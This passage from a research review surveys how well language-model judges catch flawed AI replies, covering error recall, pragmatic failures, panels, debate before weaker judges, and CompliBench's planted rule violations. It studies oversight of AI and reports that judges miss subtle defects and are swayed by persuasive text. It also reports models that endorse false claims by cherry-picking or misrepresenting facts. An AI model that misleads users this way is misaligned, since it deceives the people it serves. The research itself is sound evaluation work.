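A judge that doesn't know the answer could wrongly pass or wrongly fail a response, but in practice it often passes it. Kamoi and colleagues reported in *Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses* (2024) that leading models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 detected errors in other models' responses with very low recall.

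In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models each write feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students. The same models then judged all the feedback. Human experts labeled the feedback from six of the models and found about 7.5% of it invalid, because it either suggested something incorrect or referred to code that wasn't in the program.

This task is closer to dialogue than a finance question is, because many different comments can help a student, and the judge has to compare what the student meant the program to do with what the program does.

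Most of the judges passed more than 96% of the valid feedback comments but flagged less than 25% of the invalid ones. Suppose a judge passes exactly 96% of valid comments and flags exactly 25% of invalid ones, and it grades 1,000 comments, 75 of them invalid. It catches about 19 of the invalid comments, misses the other 56, and wrongly flags 37 of the 925 valid ones, so two-thirds of its flags are false alarms. It still agrees with the experts on 91% of the comments, slightly less than if it had passed all of them.

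Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest recall of the 14 (53.5%) and the lowest specificity (83.8%). On the same 1,000 comments, it would catch 40 of the defects and raise about 150 false alarms. Jain and colleagues describe the model as excellent at writing feedback, so being good at a task doesn't guarantee being good at judging it. Their study covers only this kind of task, and they leave open whether the rates hold elsewhere.

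### Newer models and research proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested models from late 2025 to mid-2026 on choosing the better of two proposals for AI safety research, a task that has no answer key. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote each proposal in reply to a question about a research problem. Ten safety researchers scored the proposals, discussed their scores in pairs and then revised the scores. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals in which a researcher felt strongly confident and had scored the two at least two points apart on a five-point scale.

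The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the researcher's preferred proposal 60% of the time. The other models scored as low as about 41%, and none of them was clearly better than guessing. Baig and colleagues estimated human accuracy at 77%, using the scores of researchers who had rated the same proposals but hadn't discussed them with the person whose preference served as the label. Discussion and the selection of confident judgments raised the human figure. Before the discussions, the researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time when judgments at every level of confidence were included.

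Baig and colleagues noted that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. With only 92 pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so small differences between models mean little. But the results suggest that being strong at other tasks did not make a model good at this one.

A low score on TASTE doesn't imply low recall on conversations, because judging research differs from judging dialogue. Experts often disagree about which of two proposals is better, and nobody can look up the answer, whereas anyone who has the restaurant's hours and the landing time can check whether the Harbour Grill will be open when the flight lands. TASTE also doesn't measure whether a judge could write a good proposal, so it can't show whether the two abilities are related.

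One of the models' errors may carry over to dialogue, however. When two proposals answered the same question, the models gave too much weight to how well each one answered it, despite instructions in their rubric not to focus on that. Their explanations relied on the question in 42% of these pairs, compared with 5% of pairs that answered different questions. Removing the question from the prompt raised accuracy by 17 percentage points, although there were only 18 such pairs. A dialogue judge that made the same error would favor replies that match the wording of a request over replies that serve its purpose.

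### Giving the judge a reference answer

The simplest remedy for a judge that can't do the task is to give it a reference answer. The largest improvement in *No Free Labels* came from giving the judge Phi 4 a human-written reference in pairwise comparison. On questions it had got wrong, its *κ* rose from −0.08, no better than chance, to 0.75. Krumdick and colleagues also found that GPT-4o's answers worked about as well as human-written references if people had first confirmed that they were correct.

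Giving the judge a reference answer doesn't help when the reference is wrong. Judges with a subtly incorrect reference marked many correct responses wrong because they disagreed with it. An unrelated reference did not have this effect, so a slightly wrong reference can be worse than an irrelevant one or none at all. Judges only occasionally noticed the error and overruled the reference, so developers can't rely on them to do so.

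In dialogue, a correct reference can still be too narrow. For the airport conversation, someone might write a reference that tells the user to eat before the flight because nothing nearby serves food after 11 pm. A judge might then fail an equally good reply that suggests having food delivered to the hotel. The person writing the reference also has to notice the landing time, which the evaluated model overlooked. People can write references once for a fixed set of test conversations and reuse them, but they can't write one for every live conversation.

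### Panels of judges

Several judges might catch more failures together than any one alone if they miss different ones. *LLM-FACETS* (2026), a paper on a tool for evaluating language models, cites some support for this from a 2024 experiment by Verga and colleagues, in which a panel of smaller, varied models outperformed a single leading model on several datasets, at as little as a seventh of the cost.

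The results in *Beyond Consensus* are much less encouraging about missed failures. A majority vote of all 14 judges flagged only 19.2% of the invalid feedback. This is partly because a majority vote passes any defect that most judges miss. But the judges also tended to miss the same defects. If each judge had independently caught 25% of the defects, at least seven would have flagged the same one only about 4% of the time. The actual rate was far higher, which suggests that the judges mostly caught the same obvious errors and missed the same subtle ones.

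Jain and colleagues got better results by rejecting any feedback that at least four of the 14 judges flagged. This rule caught more of the defective feedback, though still only 30.9% of it, and passed 95.5% of the valid feedback. They needed human labels to find that four votes worked best, so the panel did not remove the need for people.

The improvement looks larger in estimates of a model's overall pass rate. The largest error for any one model was 17.6 percentage points with the worst single judge, 2.8 with the four-vote rule, and 1.2 with a statistical correction that used human labels for five models. But the correction doesn't help a gate that has to stop individual replies, because an accurate pass rate doesn't show which responses are defective. The correction also assumes that each judge's recall and specificity stay the same from one evaluated model to the next, and Fiedler's measurements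 of Mistral Large and Gemma 4 suggest that they may not.

### Debate before a weaker judge

Another approach is to let a stronger model point out problems and leave the verdict to the weaker judge. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested this approach on 976 programming problems and 120 abstract logic puzzles. A strong model proposes a solution and argues for it. A critic then agrees or disagrees and gives reasons, and the weaker judge decides whether the solution is correct. The comparison condition, called consultancy, has no critic, so the judge reads only the proposer's side.

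A judge could be much worse at the puzzles than the model it graded. In one pairing, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.5% of the puzzles when working alone, while its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, solved 12.5%. Elasky and colleagues scored the judges by macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies incorrect ones, so a judge can't score well by passing every solution.

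Debate raised the score by 14.0 to 15.7 percentage points over consultancy in three of the five pairings, although with a simpler prompt the gain in one of them was only 7.3 points. In those three pairings, the judge's recall rose by 7.3 to 10.0 points, and false alarms stayed about the same. Debate made no detectable difference in the other two pairings.

Elasky and colleagues attributed debate's success in three of five pairings to two conditions. The critic must be better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge must check the critic's claims instead of summarizing them. In the two pairings where debate failed, the critic was about as accurate as the judge, and the judge did much less checking of its own once the critic joined the discussion. The researchers acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a rule. The three successful pairings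 also involved the most capable models, so general ability might explain part of the difference.

The procedure can take little compute, since one independent critique gave most of the benefit and removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference. For the airport conversation, a critic might write that the restaurant closes at 10:30 pm and the flight lands at 11. A judge that sees the whole conversation could easily confirm this, even if it would have missed the conflict on its own. A judge that sees only the last exchange would have to rely on the critic for the landing time. Elasky and colleagues tested neither situation. Their judges could see the whole problem, and a computer could check whether each solution was correct, so it remains unknown whether the gains extend to conversations.

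## Experiments on whether models recognise pragmatic failures

In *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?*, Sieker and Zarrieß (2026) had 14 models judge and produce language on the same test items to find out how closely recognizing a pragmatic failure is tied to avoiding one.

### Three tasks in two versions

*Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* (Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß, 2025) tests models with loaded questions about German politics. The questions presuppose the opposite of party positions listed in an official voting-advice tool. For example, one question asks whether voters resented the fact that the AfD, a far-right party, did not favor permanent border controls between EU states. The AfD did favor them. Llama replied that there were signs many voters were angry about this, which accepts the false presupposition instead of correcting it.

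For the production score, Sieker and Zarrieß reused models' answers from that study and from a similar one called False Scenarios. An answer counted as correct if human annotators had marked it as rejecting the presupposition. For the judging score, a model received the question, an answer and a statement of the false presupposition, and classified the answer as accepting the presupposition, rejecting it or leaving the matter unclear. A classification counted as correct if it matched the annotators' label.

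The task on articles and quantifiers tests the choice between "the" and "a", or between "both" and "all". Suppose a girl has one apple and three pears, and gives her brother the apple. "She gives him an apple" would be true but odd, because it suggests that she had several apples. Linguists explain this with a principle called Maximize Presupposition, under which speakers should prefer the wording that takes more for granted, as long as what it takes for granted is true. The researchers tested production by having models fill a gap with one of two words, and judging by showing them a completed sentence and asking whether it was appropriate.

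The deductive task is further from ordinary conversation. It uses the format of *Comparing Inferential Strategies of Humans and Large Language Models in Deductive Reasoning* (Mondorf and Plank, 2024), with problems about colored marbles in a box. In one problem, there is either a white or a black marble but not both, either a black or a pink marble but not both, and a pink marble if and only if there is a gray one. So if there is a white marble, there is a gray one. The model either judges whether such a conclusion follows or, when producing, fills in a missing color to make it follow. In this example, "pink" would work as well as "gray".

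### Who judged better than they produced

The table gives the share of correct responses for some of the models. The gap is judging minus production, in percentage points.

| Task | Model | Judging | Production | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False presuppositions (False Scenarios) | Mistral 7B | 33% | 2% | +31 |
| | Llama 8B | 44% | 16% | +28 |
| | GPT-4o | 78% | 84% | −6 |
| False presuppositions (party positions) | Mistral 7B | 38% | 10% | +28 |
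| | Llama 8B | 43% | 21% | +22 |
| | GPT-4o | 63% | 38% | +25 |
| Articles and quantifiers | Qwen-3-14B | 98% | 42% | +56 |
| | GPT-4o | 92% | 67% | +25 |
| | GPT-5 | 86% | 100% | −14 |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 82% | 100% | −18 |
| Deduction | GPT-4.1 | 41% | 69% | −28 |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5% | 32% | −27 |
| | GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 0 |

Sieker and Zarrieß conclude that many models judge pragmatic appropriateness better than they produce it, but guessing could account for some of the gaps. A model choosing at random among three labels would get 33% of the false-presupposition judgments right, which is what Mistral 7B scored on False Scenarios. A model writing an answer from scratch can't rely on guessing in the same way, so Mistral's 31-point gap between judging and producing is not evidence that it recognized false presuppositions.

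Formatting contributes to other gaps. The program that extracted the models' answers could read only 65.9% of the words Qwen-3-14B supplied in the article task. If the unreadable words were scored as errors, the model was right in about 64% of the readable cases, and counting only those cases narrows the gap from 56 points to about 34. Olmo-2-13B had a gap of 71 points, but the program could read only 38.1% of its output. Claude Sonnet 4.5's judging score on deduction is low because the program could read only 5% of its judgments, though nearly all of the readable ones were correct.

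The reverse gaps for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the article task are harder to dismiss, because the program could read all their answers. Both models supplied the right word every time but misjudged 14% and 18% of the completed sentences, respectively. So a model can reliably avoid a pragmatic mistake and still fail to judge it reliably. These error rates include both odd sentences that the models accepted and good ones that they rejected, so they don't measure recall.

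### Why a correct judgment often failed to predict correct production

A model could score well in both roles but succeed on different items. To check, Sieker and Zarrieß calculated, for each model and task,

$$\Delta_{\text{cond}} = P(\text{produces correctly} \mid \text{judges correctly}) - P(\text{produces correctly} \mid \text{judges incorrectly})$$

A large positive value means that a model tends to produce the right response on the items it judges correctly. In the article task, most values were negative. GPT-4o supplied the right word for 64.4% of the items it judged correctly and 100% of those it judged incorrectly. The second figure is based on few cases, because GPT-4o misjudged only 8% of the items.

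A model can judge a word correctly but fail to use it because it habitually writes another. Most of the models were nearly perfect at judging sentences that called for "the", but when they had to fill the gap themselves, they chose "the" no more often than chance. They were much better at supplying "a". The researchers suggest that models prefer "a" by default, perhaps partly because the word already appears in the story.

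Suppose a model always writes "a". Given 100 stories that call for "the" and 100 that call for "a", it gets only the "a" stories right. Suppose it also judges 95 of the "the" stories and 80 of the "a" stories correctly. Of the 175 stories it judged correctly, it produced the right word in 80, or 46%. Of the 25 it misjudged, it produced the right word in 20, or 80%. The difference is −34 points, even though the model is a good judge.

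The false-presupposition task gave a very different result for GPT-4o, with differences of +94 points on False Scenarios and +56 on the party positions. Llama 8B had differences of −16 and −17. These figures may partly reflect which labels each judge favored. If the models were grading their own earlier answers, a judge that called most answers rejections would be right where the model had rejected the presupposition and wrong elsewhere. This would produce a large positive difference even if the judge could barely tell rejections from acceptances. A judge that called most answers acceptances would produce a negative difference.

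This seems to conflict with the results on finance questions in *No Free Labels*, where judges did much worse on questions they had answered incorrectly. The results may differ because checking a calculation without a reference means redoing much of it, whereas "an apple" may simply read oddly. The Harbour Grill reply is probably closer to the calculation, since the judge has to compare two times.

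### A judge that already knows what is wrong

The false-presupposition task is the closest of the three to grading a real assistant, but it gives the judge a lot of help. A deployed judge would have to notice that the user was assuming something, establish that it was false, and then check whether the reply corrected it. The judges in Sieker and Zarrieß's experiment only had to do the last step. Even so, GPT-4o matched the human labels just 63% of the time on the party positions. The researchers tested only three models on this task because they needed existing human labels, so the results don't show how newer models would do.

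Other researchers give their judges similar help. The judge prompt in *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) includes both the false presupposition and the correct information, and the judge gives a response 1 if it addresses the error and 0 if it doesn't. This is a sensible way to measure the evaluated models, but a judge that scores responses accurately with this help might still miss the error without it.

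In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) turned about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge into user requests, ranging from neutral questions to demands for an article with citations. Models with reasoning switched on, including GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, failed to challenge 26% to 42% of the false claims. With the most insistent requests, the failure rate was 37% to 70%.

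The judge in that study received each claim alongside the response and labeled the response as agreeing with the claim, disagreeing with it or neutral. On 397 responses labeled by people, it reached an F1 score of 0.93 out of 1, a measure that penalizes both missed and wrongly assigned labels. The researchers already knew which claims were false, so the judge didn't have to identify them. The result is consistent with the idea that comparing a response with a stated claim is much easier than questioning the claim in the first place, although the study did not test the same models on both tasks under equal conditions.

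A judge without that help would also face persuasive text. Sathyanathan and colleagues examined 240 responses in which two models supported false claims. In 43% of them, the models selected supportive facts, left out contrary evidence or misrepresented the facts. They also found that reasoning models' responses generally seemed more confident and persuasive, whether the claim was true or false.

Telling a model what the user needs also helps it write a better reply. *Omni Demand Understanding* (2026) describes an experiment in which Gemini 3.1 Pro answered users from audio, video and the dialogue history, with or without a note stating what the user needed. The need could be inferred from the other inputs in both conditions. Human raters who didn't know which responses used the note called 40% of the pairs ties, and preferred the response written with the note in 85.8% of the rest.

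### Implied meanings and indirect requests

A judge has to work out what the user meant before it can detect that a reply missed it. Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models*, tested this with 271 implicatures, each followed by a remark that weakens or cancels it. In one telephone conversation, a speaker says, "We're close to the golf course", which suggests that the family plays golf near home. The speaker then undercuts this suggestion by adding that the house is unfortunately taking up their time.

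GPT-5.4 with reasoning scored 81% on implicatures in short invented exchanges, while people scored 91%. People scored 78% on implicatures from real telephone conversations, while the best model, Llama 3.3 70B, scored 60%. The other models in the main comparison scored below the 50% expected from guessing. Only 50 items came from real conversations, so Llama's score has a margin of error of about 14 points either way. The human score is also not strictly comparable with the models' scores, because people rated likelihood on a seven-point scale while the models answered true or false.

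Models also had trouble revising an interpretation. In the real conversations, the best model both recognized an implicature and became less confident after the cancelling remark in 40% of cases, compared with 72% for people. GPT-5.4 kept its interpretation 96% of the time when the next remark was irrelevant, but revised it appropriately only 32% of the time when the remark should have changed its confidence. Part of this may come from the measurement, because Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues estimated GPT-5.4's confidence from ten true-or-false answers, and a cancelling remark couldn't lower it if all ten were already "false".

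A dialogue judge needs this ability whenever a user changes a plan indirectly. For example, if a user asks for a taxi from the airport and later mentions that their sister is meeting their flight, a reply that books the taxi follows an instruction the user has probably dropped.

Indirect requests add another difficulty because the same words can be a request in one situation and a plain question in another. *DRInQ* (Arai and Ren, 2026) kept a question fixed and varied the situation. When a timid guest asks a host sitting by an open, drafty window, "Don't you feel cold?", the intended meaning is "Please close the window." In other situations, the same question is an offer or a rebuke. Models had to pick the intended meaning from five options.

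On 400 hard items, OpenAI's o3 scored highest of the 12 models at 67%, and GPT-5 scored 62%. People averaged 88%. Arai and Ren chose some of these items because models and people disagreed about them, which makes the gap between models and people larger than it would be on ordinary items. On the full set, GPT-4o scored 82%.

The models often read too much into a situation. When an older sibling confidently asked a younger one, "Do you need me to carry some of your shopping?", people understood an offer of help, but a model chose "You clearly can't handle that by yourself." A judge with this tendency would wrongly flag harmless replies, while one that took indirect requests literally would miss failures. *Evaluating Large language models on Understanding Korean indirect Speech acts* (2025), an older test, found mainly the literal kind of error. Most models did much worse on indirect utterances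 than on direct ones.

These tests measure how well a model interprets what someone means, not how well it grades replies. A model that picks "Please close the window" from a list of possible meanings may still pass the reply "No, I'm fine", particularly if its rubric is based on whether the reply answers the question.

### Grading whole replies

*ProactBench* (Harfi, Salimi and colleagues, 2026) is the closest match to a dialogue judge's work, because its judge reads a conversation and grades a complete reply. It tested whether 16 models act on needs that a user has implied but not stated. In one of the 198 dialogues, the user has finished preparing for an event and mentions loading the car after work tomorrow. One reply wishes the user a safe drive. A better one suggests packing in reverse order, so that the equipment needed first comes out first.

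After the user had signaled that the task was finished, 14 of the 16 models gave a fully satisfactory reply in fewer than 20% of cases. GPT-5.5 did so in 37.2%. General ability did not predict these results well. Kimi K2.6 was close to GPT-5.5 on several coding and mathematics tests but scored only 7.4%. In a separate set of tests for AI agents, *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) found that the best of 16 models met the unstated requirements in 48.3% of 205 scenarios.

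Harfi and colleagues also compared their judge, GPT-5.4, with human raters who used the same rubric to mark replies as pass, partial or fail. On the 45 replies with enough human ratings for a majority verdict, the judge matched the majority on 29, or 64%. Only three of the 16 disagreements were between a pass and a fail. The judge agreed with people least when the reply had to respond to a need implied by a single detail, and most when the user had already signed off.

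The choice of judge also affected the results. For replies after the user had signed off, GPT-5.5 came first with each judge, but its lead over the next model was 25.5 points with GPT-5.4 as the judge, 8.2 with Claude Opus 4.7 and 5.0 with Kimi K2.6. A developer who relied on GPT-5.4 alone might have greatly overestimated the lead.

This is fairly good evidence that a recent model can apply a pragmatic criterion to whole replies, with frequent but mostly small disagreements. However, the judge again had help, because another copy of GPT-5.4 had written a rubric for each tested turn, stating the inference a good reply should make.

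A general rubric based on pragmatics may be too loose to replace such specific ones. *Not What, But How* (2026) has a judge give a yes or no for each group of Grice's maxims, but defines the maxims mainly by form. Relation requires a reply to address the user's post without changing the subject, and Quality requires it to appear genuine and reliable in style. The test does not cover factual correctness. The Harbour Grill reply stays on the subject and is clear and brief, so it could well pass all four.

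Being good at conversation might even make a model a worse judge. In *Flout at Your Own Risk* (2026), models collaborating on a task failed as both speakers and listeners, but the listeners sometimes recovered when a speaker had left out something important. If a judge fills in a missing fact in the same way, it may not notice that the user never received it.

### Failures that these tests leave out

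None of these experiments measures how often a judge catches a reply that is true but implies something false, as when Grice's passer-by recommends a garage that has closed. The experiments also don't have a judge grade literal replies to indirect requests, such as "Yes, I can" in answer to a question about the last train. Sieker and Zarrieß note that their results may not extend to implicature, or to conversational repair, in which speakers notice and fix a misunderstanding.

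The tests include false assumptions made by the user but not those made by the assistant, as when it asks which of two bookings to cancel although the user has made only one. Sarcasm and humor are also largely missing, and *Not What, But How* explicitly excludes them. The tests cover only English, German and Korean, and what counts as a polite hint or an adequate answer varies between cultures.

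## Benchmarks with violations planted in realistic dialogues

A deployed judge usually lacks the hints that judges had in the presupposition and ProactBench experiments, so it has to find the defect in a long conversation on its own. Researchers can test this ability with planted violations, which are errors they add to a dialogue. They know where each error is and which rule it breaks, so they can calculate recall without asking people to search every conversation.

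### Good answers to the wrong instruction

*Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLMBar, an early test of this kind. In each of its 419 pairs of responses to single instructions, one response follows the instruction and the other departs from it, often in a more engaging tone. For 134 of the pairs, the researchers found a second instruction that resembled the first and used a polished answer to it as the bad response. For these pairs, the judge had to prefer a plain answer to the right request over a better-written answer to a slightly different one.

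To build the 319 adversarial pairs, Zeng and colleagues discarded candidates that ChatGPT-based judges mostly got right, then checked the rest by hand and corrected or removed faulty ones. GPT-4 chose the right response 73.1% of the time with a simple prompt and 82.8% with a prompt that listed general rules and had it first write its own criteria and answer. Human experts agreed with each other on 95% of a sample. Asking GPT-4 to reason before its verdict lowered its score from 80.8% to 76.6%, because it often favored the more polished response in its reasoning.

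LLMBar covers only single exchanges. A company's assistant has to follow many rules over many turns, and different rules apply at different points.

### How CompliBench plants its violations

*COMPLIBENCH* (Yang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tests judges on that harder task, using three kinds of guidelines. Universal rules apply throughout, such as always showing empathy. Workflow rules set out the steps for one type of request, such as booking a flight. Conditional rules require an action when something happens, such as transferring a user who asks for a person. (An unrelated test of Android code, from *Can Large Language Models Detect Real-World Android Software Compliance Violations?* (2025), has the same name.)

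The researchers built the dialogues in six steps:

1. They collected guidelines from real companies in air travel, health care and insurance, and anonymized them. A language model expanded the collection with ten types of user request per industry and three workflows for each. Other models looked for rules that overlapped or conflicted.
2. A model wrote altered versions of individual rules that were incompatible with the originals. Changing "provide at most 3 options" to "provide at only 2 options" would not count, because an assistant that offers two options obeys both.
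3. A model rewrote the assistant's reply to follow each altered rule. One judge checked that the assistant's behavior had really changed, and another looked for a violation of the original rule. The researchers kept the altered rule only if the first judge saw a change and the second found no violation.
4. For each dialogue, they replaced 30% of the workflow rules with altered ones. Half the time they also replaced one conditional rule.
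5. One model played the user and steered the conversation toward the altered rules. A second chose the rule that applied at each turn, and a third wrote the assistant's reply. Several judges checked that the reply followed the chosen rule, and the assistant tried again if it didn't.
6. A turn counted as a violation if its rule was an altered one, and as compliant if not.

This produced 318 dialogues, averaging 16.6 turns and 3.7 violations each. The judge under test reads the whole dialogue and the original guidelines, so it has what it needs to find each violation, and it has a category to record it under. A miss therefore points to the first of the four causes, a failure to recognize the problem.

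### What the judges caught

Yang and colleagues report three measures:

- Violation detection accuracy is the share of violated turns that the judge flags, even if it names the wrong rule. This is recall, counted by turn.
- Strict guideline accuracy is the share of compliant turns that the judge passes while also naming the right rule.
- Conversation-level accuracy is the share of dialogues in which both the verdict and the rule are right at every turn.

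The table gives the lowest and highest result across the three industries.

| Judge | Violations detected | Compliant turns fully correct | Dialogues fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 90.6–95.3% | 87.7–92.4% | 49.1–57.1% |
| GPT-5 | 77.7–83.9% | 91.7–92.9% | 28.4–47.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 81.8–90.4% | 78.2–87.3% | 21.2–39.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 86.9–93.1% | 73.4–79.4% | 17.6–25.9% |
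| GPT-4o | 50.6–57.0% | 82.7–90.4% | 11.3–17.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 26.0–32.0% | 44.4–49.3% | 1.2–1.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on CompliBench data | 86.6–88.7% | 87.1–89.1% | 39.4–51.5% |

Judges look worse in the last column than in the others, partly because small error rates add up over a dialogue. A judge that is right on 90% of turns, with independent errors, would get ten turns in a row right only 35% of the time. Naming the wrong rule on one harmless turn is also enough for the whole dialogue to count as wrong. The first column matters most for missed failures, and it varies widely between models. GPT-4o missed nearly half of the violations, while Gemini 3 Pro missed between 5% and 9%.

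### How GPT-5 missed violations

Yang and colleagues read 256 violations that GPT-5 had missed. In 180 of them (70%), GPT-5 had matched the turn to the wrong rule. The assistant had broken one step of the workflow in a way that resembled another step. Suppose an assistant asks for payment details when it should be confirming the user's identity. A judge that matches this turn to the payment step will find that the assistant did that step well.

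In another 33 cases, GPT-5 overlooked evidence that was plainly there. Of these, 31 were in health care, where it missed, for example, that the assistant had never asked for a required document.

In 41 cases, 25 of them in the airline dialogues, GPT-5 recognized the rule but accepted something that wasn't equivalent to what the rule required. In one, a user reports that a wheelchair was damaged on a flight and asks how to claim. The rule requires the assistant to "transfer to a human agent or claims workflow". The assistant apologizes, offers to file the claim and starts collecting the details itself. GPT-5 passed this response on the grounds that the assistant had started a claims workflow.

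Yang and colleagues count that as a miss because no transfer took place. But the rule lists a claims workflow as an alternative to a person, so GPT-5's reading is defensible. The error would be much clearer if the rule had listed only a human agent.

The wheelchair reply is also nearly the reverse of the Harbour Grill reply, since it seems helpful but breaks a written rule. CompliBench measures how well judges catch broken rules. Its results apply to pragmatic failures only to the extent that catching those failures requires the same skills, such as tracking what happened earlier in a conversation.

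### Hard cases and doubtful labels

Step 3 removed every altered rule whose violation a judge had detected, so the miss rates are for hard cases. GPT-5 would probably catch a larger share of ordinary violations of written rules than the 78% to 84% it caught here.

The same filter can let in errors. When the second judge finds no violation, it may have missed a subtle one, as the researchers intend, or it may be right, and the benchmark then labels an acceptable reply as a violation. The first judge doesn't distinguish these cases because it checks only that the behavior changed. A human expert agreed with the second judge on 84 of 100 sampled replies, but that figure doesn't show the agreement rate for replies the judge had called compliant, which are the ones that matter here. Zeng and colleagues used a similar filter for LLMBar but then examined every pair by hand.

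*RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that hard items are more likely to have bad labels. Tang and colleagues generated pairs of conversations about reference documents and planted a single flaw in one conversation of each pair. They checked 120 pairs by hand and found 17 with a wrong or ambiguous label, concentrated among the pairs that judges found hardest. A small model trained on the hardest fifth of the pairs scored less than half as well as one trained on the easiest three-fifths. They therefore drop the hardest 5% from their published test.

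Bad labels probably affect no more than a tenth of the violations in CompliBench, which is too few to explain all of GPT-5's misses. Gemini 3 Pro flagged at least 90% of the turns labeled as violations in every industry, and at most about 12% of the compliant turns. If many of the labeled violations were really acceptable replies, it should have flagged fewer of them.

### Training a small judge

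The last two rows of the table show how much training can help. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on 1,400 examples from the airline industry. GPT-5 had written the reasoning for each example after seeing the correct labels, so the small model learned from better reasoning than GPT-5 would have produced without them. The trained model beat GPT-5 at detecting violations in all three industries, although Gemini 3 Pro still detected more.

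The trained judge did about as well in health care and insurance as in air travel, so it had not just memorized airline rules. But the same procedure produced the violations in all three industries, so the judge may have learned what that procedure's violations look like. Only a test on real conversations could rule this out.

Other results also suggest that model size matters less than training for this kind of task. *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (2025) describes a trained model with 4 billion parameters that came close to much larger ones at detecting policy violations by AI agents. Models trained to detect unsafe content instead did poorly on the same test. In *Policy Compliance of User Requests in Natural Language for AI Systems* (2026), models not trained for the task had to say whether a user's request was allowed and which policies it violated. A model with 120 billion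 parameters got 55% right, while models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters each got 53%.

Small trained judges have done less well on LLMBar. In *VERA* (2026), judges with 8 billion and 14 billion parameters scored about 65% and 70% on the adversarial pairs, below GPT-4's 2023 score with a simple prompt.

### Newer judges

Stronger models have appeared since Yang and colleagues released their results in April 2026, and some have been evaluated on other benchmarks. Tang and colleagues used RankJudge to compare 21 judges, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. RankJudge includes failures that span turns, such as when an assistant contradicts what it said earlier or forgets an instruction from the start of the conversation. Earlier benchmarks such as ContextualJudgeBench, which also supplies documents but has only single-turn responses, lack these. Another of the seven flaws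 RankJudge covers is a pragmatic failure, in which the assistant picks one meaning of an ambiguous question without asking which the user intended.

A judge got credit only if it identified the better conversation, the flawed turn and the type of flaw. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first, 92 rating points ahead of GPT-5.5, which on the researchers' scale means its odds of being fully right about a given pair were 1.7 times as high. Weaker judges tended to label every kind of flaw as evasion, and rarely reported that the assistant should have asked for clarification.

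GPT-5.5 had an advantage because it had also written the conversations. When Claude Opus 4.7 wrote them instead, GPT-5.5 fell from second place to seventh and Opus rose from eleventh to third, while Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed first. The ratings compare judges with one another and don't measure the share of flaws each judge caught.

*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) includes a small check of recall for newer models. A committee of Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 looked for policy violations in 30 runs by AI agents. It caught one of the five runs in which people had found violations, but agreed with the people on 24 of the 30 runs (80%). Five runs with violations are too few to estimate a rate, and the two human annotators had initially disagreed about three runs. Still, the result gives some reason to doubt that stronger models have solved the problem.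 *Catching One in Five* (2026), which reports low recall in a live ordering agent, gives another.

### Whether judges are too strict or too lenient

Yang and colleagues conclude that judges are too strict with compliant turns and too lenient with violations. They base this only on GPT-5's errors, and the evidence for strictness is weak. GPT-5 named the wrong rule in 119 of its 208 errors on compliant turns. In the researchers' example, it rightly passed a polite goodbye but attributed it to the rule about transfers. GPT-5's specificity was between about 92% and 97%, depending on how many of the 119 also had the wrong verdict. Its recall was lower, at 78% to 84%, so it was mainly lenient.

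By contrast, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi K2.5 scored higher in the table on violations than on compliant turns. That doesn't prove they were too strict, because they also lost points for naming the wrong rule. Yang and colleagues did score reward models, which developers train to rate responses, on the verdict alone. Those results show that leniency varies from judge to judge. One reward model passed at least 95% of the compliant turns but caught fewer than half of the violations. Another caught at least 89% of the violations but passed no more than a quarter of the compliant turns.

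In some of the cases where GPT-5 really was too strict, it had failed to understand the user. One user asked, "Could you email those to me?" The rule required the assistant to ask whether the user preferred email or text message, but the user had already answered that, so the assistant sensibly asked for the email address. GPT-5 flagged the skipped question as a violation.

Judges can be far stricter outside CompliBench. *PROBE* (2026) compares a judge with two human annotators on 207 possible policy violations by AI agents. The judge flagged 77% of them, while the annotators flagged 20%. The judge missed 4 violations and raised 121 false alarms, for a recall of 90% and a specificity of 27%.

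Whether a rejection is a false alarm depends on the standard used to check it. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) gives three examples of customer-service conversations that GPT-6 Sol rejected even though the assistant had done what the user asked. In two of them, the assistant sent a message and used a software tool in the same turn, which the company's policy prohibits. The automatic check used for comparison tests only whether the request was completed, so it counts these rejections as mistakes, though GPT-6 Sol may well have been right about the policy. A developer who wants to know whether users got what they needed should ask the judge that separately.

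### A word check that became a meaning check

A judge can also depart from a rule that needs no interpretation. Zhang (2026), in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, described to several models an invented world where every measurable quantity shrinks by 1% a second. The models had to work out its laws without using any of more than 20 banned words, including "energy", "friction" and "damping". Using a banned word anywhere broke the rule, even to say that the concept didn't apply.

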